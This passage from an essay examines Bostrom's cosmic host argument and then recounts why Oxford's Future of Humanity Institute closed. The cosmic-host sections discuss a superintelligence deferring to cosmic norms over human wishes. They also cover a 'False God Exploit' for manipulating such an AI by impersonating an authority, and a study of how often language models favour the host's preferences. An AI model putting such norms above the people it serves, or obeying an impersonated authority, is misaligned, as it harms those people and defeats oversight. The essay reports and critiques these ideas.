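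Bostrom could reply that he wrote about politics elsewhere, and that philosophers may assume one problem is solved in order to study the next. He also discusses in the book how unchecked population growth could bring back scarcity. But the two problems aren't fully separate, because some of the sources of value he thinks would remain depend on other people, and therefore on how society is organized. Status would still be scarce, because not everybody can be above average. And if people can redesign their own minds, somebody has to decide whether parents, employers or governments may redesign other people's.

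### Morality above the human level

The third line of work concerned whether humans alone should decide what a good future is. *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom, 2022), a draft of 44 numbered remarks, sketched a theory of morality as a kind of social norm. In this theory, a society's moral norms are the rules that would describe how its members praise and blame one another if they corrected simple mistakes. For example, someone condemned for a theft that never took place has broken no norm, because people would stop condemning them once they knew the facts.

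The correction has to be slight. Knowing that an angry crowd would forgive you after a million years of reflection doesn't help, because the crowd won't reflect for that long.

Powerful people have more say in which norms develop, so this theory could leave the weak unprotected. Bostrom replied that norms protecting them may have arisen anyway, perhaps through compassion or because one elite faction made a deal with ordinary people to defeat a rival faction. Powerful people who care about the weak can also help them directly. These replies explain how the weak might be protected, but not why it would be wrong to abandon them in a society whose norms allowed it. He considered answering that our word "wrong" refers to our own norms, so it still applies to such a society even if its members use the word differently.

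Communities and their norms are nested within larger ones. A family has rules, and so do its country and humanity as a whole. Bostrom suggested that the highest level might be the norms of a "cosmic host", the entity or group of entities whose preferences carry most weight in the whole of existence.

### The argument for good cosmic citizens

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, applied this idea to AI. The text is a rough manuscript, version 0.5, written almost entirely in bullet points. It even equates 60 million deaths a year with 1.4% of the people alive, when the true share is about 0.75%. The main steps are:

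1. A cosmic host probably exists. It might consist of advanced civilizations elsewhere in a very large or infinite universe, beings who are running our world as a computer simulation, a god, or superintelligences that humans will create.
2. The host may care about places it doesn't control, such as Earth, and may be able to influence them indirectly.
3. Its members may share norms. They might meet and negotiate, or develop similar values as they mature. Members that can never meet might still cooperate, if each predicts how the others will decide and takes that into account.
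4. We would have reason to respect those norms. The host might be able to reward or punish us. Its members may also understand morality better than we do, and it may simply be right to defer to them.
5. We should therefore build superintelligence that becomes a "good cosmic citizen", which is cooperative and doesn't insist on getting its own way.
6. The host may want us to build it, because a superintelligence could work out the norms and act on them far better than we can.

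Bostrom illustrated the claim that deference may simply be right with the example of sharing a sleeping compartment on a train with people who all want the window open. You may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if you are so strong that nobody could stop you from closing it.

He tentatively concluded that the host would probably not mind a short delay to superintelligence, but would mind one that might prevent it forever. He compared two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead stops to check its safety measures, and competition eventually ends the pause. In the other, campaigners persuade governments to impose a worldwide moratorium, and the agencies that enforce it gain power and may extend it. He thought the second was more likely to become permanent. He raised similar worries about pauses in his 2026 paper on timing, though there he argued from the interests of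 people alive now.

### Objections and replies

The first step is less secure than the number of possible hosts suggests, because the host most likely to exist is the one we have least practical reason to obey. If the universe is infinite, advanced civilizations almost certainly exist, but most would be too far away ever to affect us. Simulators could affect us at any moment, but we have much less reason to believe in them. Bostrom doubted that the observable universe contains other civilizations, a question FHI's work on the Fermi paradox had left open.

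Some religious readers find the first step natural. *God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024) argues that it is incoherent to trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. This inference is hasty, since humanity could be among the first to reach superhuman intelligence.

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique from early 2026, treats the argument as a series of steps that must all hold. The host's members must be rational in roughly our sense, able to coordinate across enormous distances, and interested in what happens elsewhere. Alien minds might meet none of these conditions. Some civilizations might stay silent out of fear, and others might not care what happens elsewhere. If one power dominates the rest, its rules are commands rather than norms, so we have a reason to obey them, but not necessarily a moral one.

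Even if the ladder holds, we still don't know what the norms are. In *Base Camp*, Bostrom guessed that they include not harming things the host is likely to care about, cooperating for mutual benefit, contributing to a common pool of resources, and being modest. He suggested that they might all reduce to something as simple as "loving kindness". *What can we say about the cosmic host* proposes a similar minimal set, which includes keeping accurate beliefs, giving some weight to every being that matters morally, prioritizing the prevention of extreme suffering, and avoiding irreversible steps. These are sensible principles, but people can accept them without believing in a host. The idea makes a practical difference only where cosmic norms differ from ordinary decency, and nobody has any evidence of what they require in those cases.

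That gap makes a conflict with human values more worrying. Bostrom noted that it might be technically easier to make a superintelligence acceptable to the host than to align it fully with what humans want. An AI could then be an excellent cosmic citizen and still be disastrous for humans. He offered two partial replies, that the norms may let each civilization keep some resources for its own purposes and that human wishes take relatively few resources to satisfy. Most people would much rather be certain of having one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred. This resembles the compromise with digital minds, except that the other party's terms are unknown.

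The critique suggests a more cautious approach, in which an AI gives cosmic norms very little weight at first and more only as evidence accumulates that they exist and what they are. This would limit the damage if the theory is wrong, but it wouldn't stop someone from fabricating the evidence. In one of the conversations between language models in a follow-up study, *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, Google's Gemini called this danger the "False God Exploit", in which someone manipulates an AI that defers to a cosmic authority by impersonating one.

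The same study tested whether language models favour cosmic norms. The researcher used 30 fictional dilemmas, each with one answer prioritising human welfare, one prioritising the reduction of suffering and one prioritising the host's preferences. With no special instructions, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's preferences 18% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus models 3% to 7% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT models 0% to 11%. When the instructions assumed a 90% chance that the host exists, Gemini's figure rose to 35%, but Claude Opus 4.6's rose by only three percentage points.

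Gemini moved even further, by 25 points, when the instructions left out aliens and simulations and only asked it to reason about policies that many different agents could adopt. Most of the tests had only three runs, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The results can't show what a superintelligence would conclude, but they suggest that an AI's attitude to cosmic norms depends heavily on who trained it and what instructions it receives. This casts some doubt on Bostrom's hope that a superintelligence would discover the norms for itself.

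## Why did the institute close?

The Faculty of Philosophy had been restricting the Future of Humanity Institute's hiring and fundraising for more than three years by the time Bostrom published *Deep Utopia*, and many of the institute's researchers had left. In its closing statement, the institute cited "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Oxford gave no specific reason in its public statements.

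The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), gives the fullest independent account, based on interviews with Bostrom and former staff. Together with Sandberg's final report, it yields this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2020 | The faculty freezes FHI's hiring and fundraising |
| 2021 | GovAI leaves Oxford, and Owen Cotton-Barratt resigns in August |
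| 2022 | FHI loses the ability to update its website |
| November 2022 | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapses |
| 9 January 2023 | Bostrom publishes a racist email he wrote in 1996, with an apology; the university then suspends him |
| August 2023 | The university clears Bostrom, and he returns to work |
| Late 2023 | The faculty decides not to renew the remaining staff's contracts |
| 16 April 2024 | The institute closes |

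According to Ough, FHI sometimes negotiated an exception to the freeze. But most researchers were on short contracts, so the institute shrank quickly once it could not freely replace those who left. By June 2022 the headcount had fallen to its 2017 level. That month Tanya Singh, who had sometimes worked 22-hour days to keep the office running, also left. The faculty sent a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

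Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who told him he would have to return his computer. Bostrom told Ough that the closure was a relief, because he had expected the faculty to let the institute "bleed out".

### The dispute with the faculty

Sandberg describes the final years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". In his best-known example, it took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it. One of the institute's administrators jokingly named that amount of work "the Oxford".

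Delays of this kind could also stop research. Jan Kulveit led an FHI project that forecast the first wave of COVID-19, and a philanthropic funder offered money to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world. The grant proved too difficult for the university to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

The faculty's chair declined to comment to Ough, so most of the case against FHI comes from people who had worked there. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The university criticised staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once forgot to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a guest, and the faculty had to pay the monthly bills. This helps to explain why FHI had so little goodwill, though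 none of it would justify closing an institute.

Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty cared about well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI cared about ideas that could improve the world. Bostrom said that FHI's agenda changed, while the faculty might hire someone to teach ancient philosophy and look for a replacement 40 years later. FHI had also grown larger than the faculty, and most of its researchers were not philosophers.

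A comment in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, an online discussion of the closure, quotes Sandberg comparing Oxford to a coral reef with nooks where colourful fish can hide. He described FHI as a fish that "grew too big for its hole" and then had to either enlarge the hole, which upset the neighbours, or remain exposed to predators.

Oxford's private explanation was similar. According to Bostrom, the university told him it lacked the operational bandwidth to manage FHI. If so, both sides thought the arrangement had become unworkable and disagreed mainly about who was responsible.

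Two attempts to improve matters seem to have made them worse. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff said this was badly received. Then, in his resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Cotton-Barratt sent the letter to staff and some allies, and someone else passed it to the faculty. Bostrom considered the letter well-meant but said it "set us back administratively by about a year".

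The Global Priorities Institute belonged to the same faculty, shared FHI's last building and also studied very large questions, but it outlasted FHI. Ough describes it as less zany and easier for other academics to recognize as scholarship. The faculty's rules therefore did not force every institute of this kind to close, though this one had less history with the faculty and fitted its standards better.

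Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had visited FHI twice, speculated on his blog about how the clash might have developed. Someone convinced that even a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of catastrophe is urgent may find ordinary academic rituals almost perverse and start to ignore them, and relations with the rest of the university then decline. Häggström based this largely on his own reactions, but it fits the complaints about risk assessments.

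FHI's staff had anticipated some of these problems. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of Ough's (2025) book on people who try to prevent catastrophes, describes a 2019 brainstorming session about threats to the institute's existence. Many people suggested administrative trouble, and some specifically mentioned a hiring freeze. Another popular suggestion was that too much of FHI's work stayed in private documents and had no wider effect. This apparently happened to the list of suggestions too.

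Senior staff later discussed handing management to a chief executive while Bostrom directed the research. They also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics department, or leaving the university as GovAI had. Staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford affiliation. Some suspected the philosophy faculty of blocking the move to physics, though Ough reports no proof. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

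### What Oxford said

The student newspaper Cherwell reported in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* that a university spokesperson called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. In reply to detailed questions from Ough, the university said that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and that other Oxford researchers would probably continue work in the field.

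Some outsiders sympathized with Oxford. In *FHI has shut down yesterday*, another online discussion, one commenter argued that FHI had blurred the line between research and activism, citing its paper proposing a national institute for biological security. Another replied that social scientists routinely publish policy recommendations, many of them more controversial. If so, the paper is an unlikely cause of the closure, and Oxford has not complained publicly about FHI's policy work.

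### The email

Bostrom had sent the email at age 23 to a mailing list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to radically improve human biology. In a discussion of offensive ways of speaking, he wrote that Black people were "more stupid" than white people, and that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He added that he did not dislike Black people, and used a racial slur to describe how most listeners would interpret such a statement. He says he apologized within 24 hours.

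The email was found by Émile P. Torres, a former supporter and later critic of longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. When Bostrom heard that it was about to be published, he released it himself, and Sandberg posted it on Twitter.

In the new apology, Bostrom wrote that he completely repudiated the "disgusting email". He called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrients and healthcare leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive capacity. He said that whether genes contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise. Torres and other critics took both texts as evidence that eugenics motivated longtermism. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology too, and one former colleague called it "insensitive".

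The university suspended Bostrom while it and the faculty investigated. In August 2023, the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

There is no direct evidence that the email caused the closure. The freeze had begun more than two years before the email became public. A commenter in *FHI has shut down yesterday*, who had been consulted about FHI's position in Oxford for an earlier review, recalled that relations were "already highly dysfunctional" before the controversy. Bostrom says he asked the university whether the email had anything to do with its decision and was told it did not. Oxford has not contradicted him. Timelines Wiki links the controversy to the closure in its overview but gives no source there.

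The inquiry may still have had an indirect effect, since the faculty's decision not to renew the contracts came within months of it. During his suspension, Bostrom could not contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. Staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but according to Ough the university would discuss that only with the director, whom it had suspended. FHI therefore had nobody to negotiate for it while its survival was in doubt, though a negotiator might not have saved it.

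### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, planned to give large sums to longtermist causes. In the summer of 2022, many people in FHI's building, including some of its staff, travelled back and forth to his base in the Bahamas. Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved. When FTX collapsed that November, it emerged that Bankman-Fried had defrauded his customers. The scandal damaged the reputation of effective altruism and associated groups, including FHI.

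FTX was more of a hoped-for funder than an established one. Sandberg does not include it among FHI's major funders, and Ough does not mention any grant from it to the institute. Lack of money does not explain the closure, because FHI had grant money it could not spend. The FTX scandal may have made the faculty less willing to help, but nobody has produced evidence that it influenced the decision.

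### Where the people went

Bostrom did not look for another university post, and told Ough that he had had his "fill of academia". By April 2024 his website listed him as principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which did not seem to have its own website. He published a proposal for open global investment in 2025 and a paper on the timing of superintelligence in 2026. He may not write another book, because he thinks AGI could arrive too soon to justify a project that takes years.

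Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm, where Ough expected him to have much the same freedom to choose his subjects as he had at FHI. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg described handing in his FHI laptop as losing part of his "extended mind". After the closure, Ord worked on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. By 2025 he had joined Forethought, as had Fin Moorhouse, a former FHI research scholar.

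Forethought comes closest of the newer groups to continuing FHI's macrostrategy research. It studies the transition to superintelligent AI and employs William MacAskill. It is based in Oxford and is not affiliated with the university, so it avoids the faculty's rules but lacks the academic standing that FHI's staff had been unwilling to give up.

Others moved further from the broad questions. By 2025 Stuart Armstrong was chief mathematician at a start-up he had co-founded to develop safe AI, and Eric Drexler was still working on AI governance and strategy. Ough does not trace the biosecurity and digital-minds researchers individually, but he reports that dozens of former FHI staff work at leading AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. Research on FHI's subjects has continued, though less of it happens in one place.

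Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes that the university designed it to replace FHI, with new staff and more respect for classical philosophy. Whether or not he is right, the lab suggests that the faculty did not object to broad questions about AI as such.

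### Could anyone rebuild it?

Sandberg's main regret is that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics". He writes that FHI made serious mistakes in its messages to other parts of the university because it misjudged how people would take them, and he advises a new institute to find friendly insiders who can explain each side to the other. He also warns against insisting on conventional academic credentials, a rule that sometimes made it practically impossible for FHI to hire people from under-represented groups.

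Some of this advice is hard to combine. Sandberg recommends protecting eccentric researchers from bureaucracy and lists a lack of interest in organizational politics among FHI's defining traits, but he also says a new institute must not ignore the politics of its host. Someone therefore has to handle the politics for the researchers. At FHI this was the job of the director, who by all accounts spent little time on it. The abandoned plan for a separate chief executive might have helped if FHI had tried it before relations broke down.

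In the final report, Sandberg quotes an unnamed member of the institute who doubts that there is any template to copy. The member thinks FHI depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture, and that an administrator who copied its structure would be imitating only the surface, like a "cargo cult". But the member also thinks FHI can be replicated to the extent that it proved such a place possible and its culture has spread. Sandberg largely accepts this, and concludes that founders should start by asking which topics matter most.

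Carla Zoe Cremer, a former research scholar and co-author of *Democratising Risk*, told Ough that Bostrom's "autocratic" style overrode signs that things were going wrong. She said stubbornness may suit a philosopher, but not the head of an institute that has to operate in a deeply political environment. Cotton-Barratt's letter supports part of her criticism, though he thought the world had lost "somewhere special".

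Ord organized a gathering at an Oxford pub that staff called the institute's wake. In his eulogy he said the closure had been "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes, and that it might be all right if nothing replaced FHI. Sandberg was glad FHI had not outlived its purpose, since organizations can lose their mission and go on using resources that others need. But he also told Ough that the world would make better progress with more places like it, and compared them to the cafés of 1920s Vienna and the research centre Xerox PARC. These examples are famous because they succeeded, so a funder can't use them to estimate how often such experiments fail. One proposal for a successor, an "FHI of the West" in Berkeley, California, had appeared by the time Ough's book came out.
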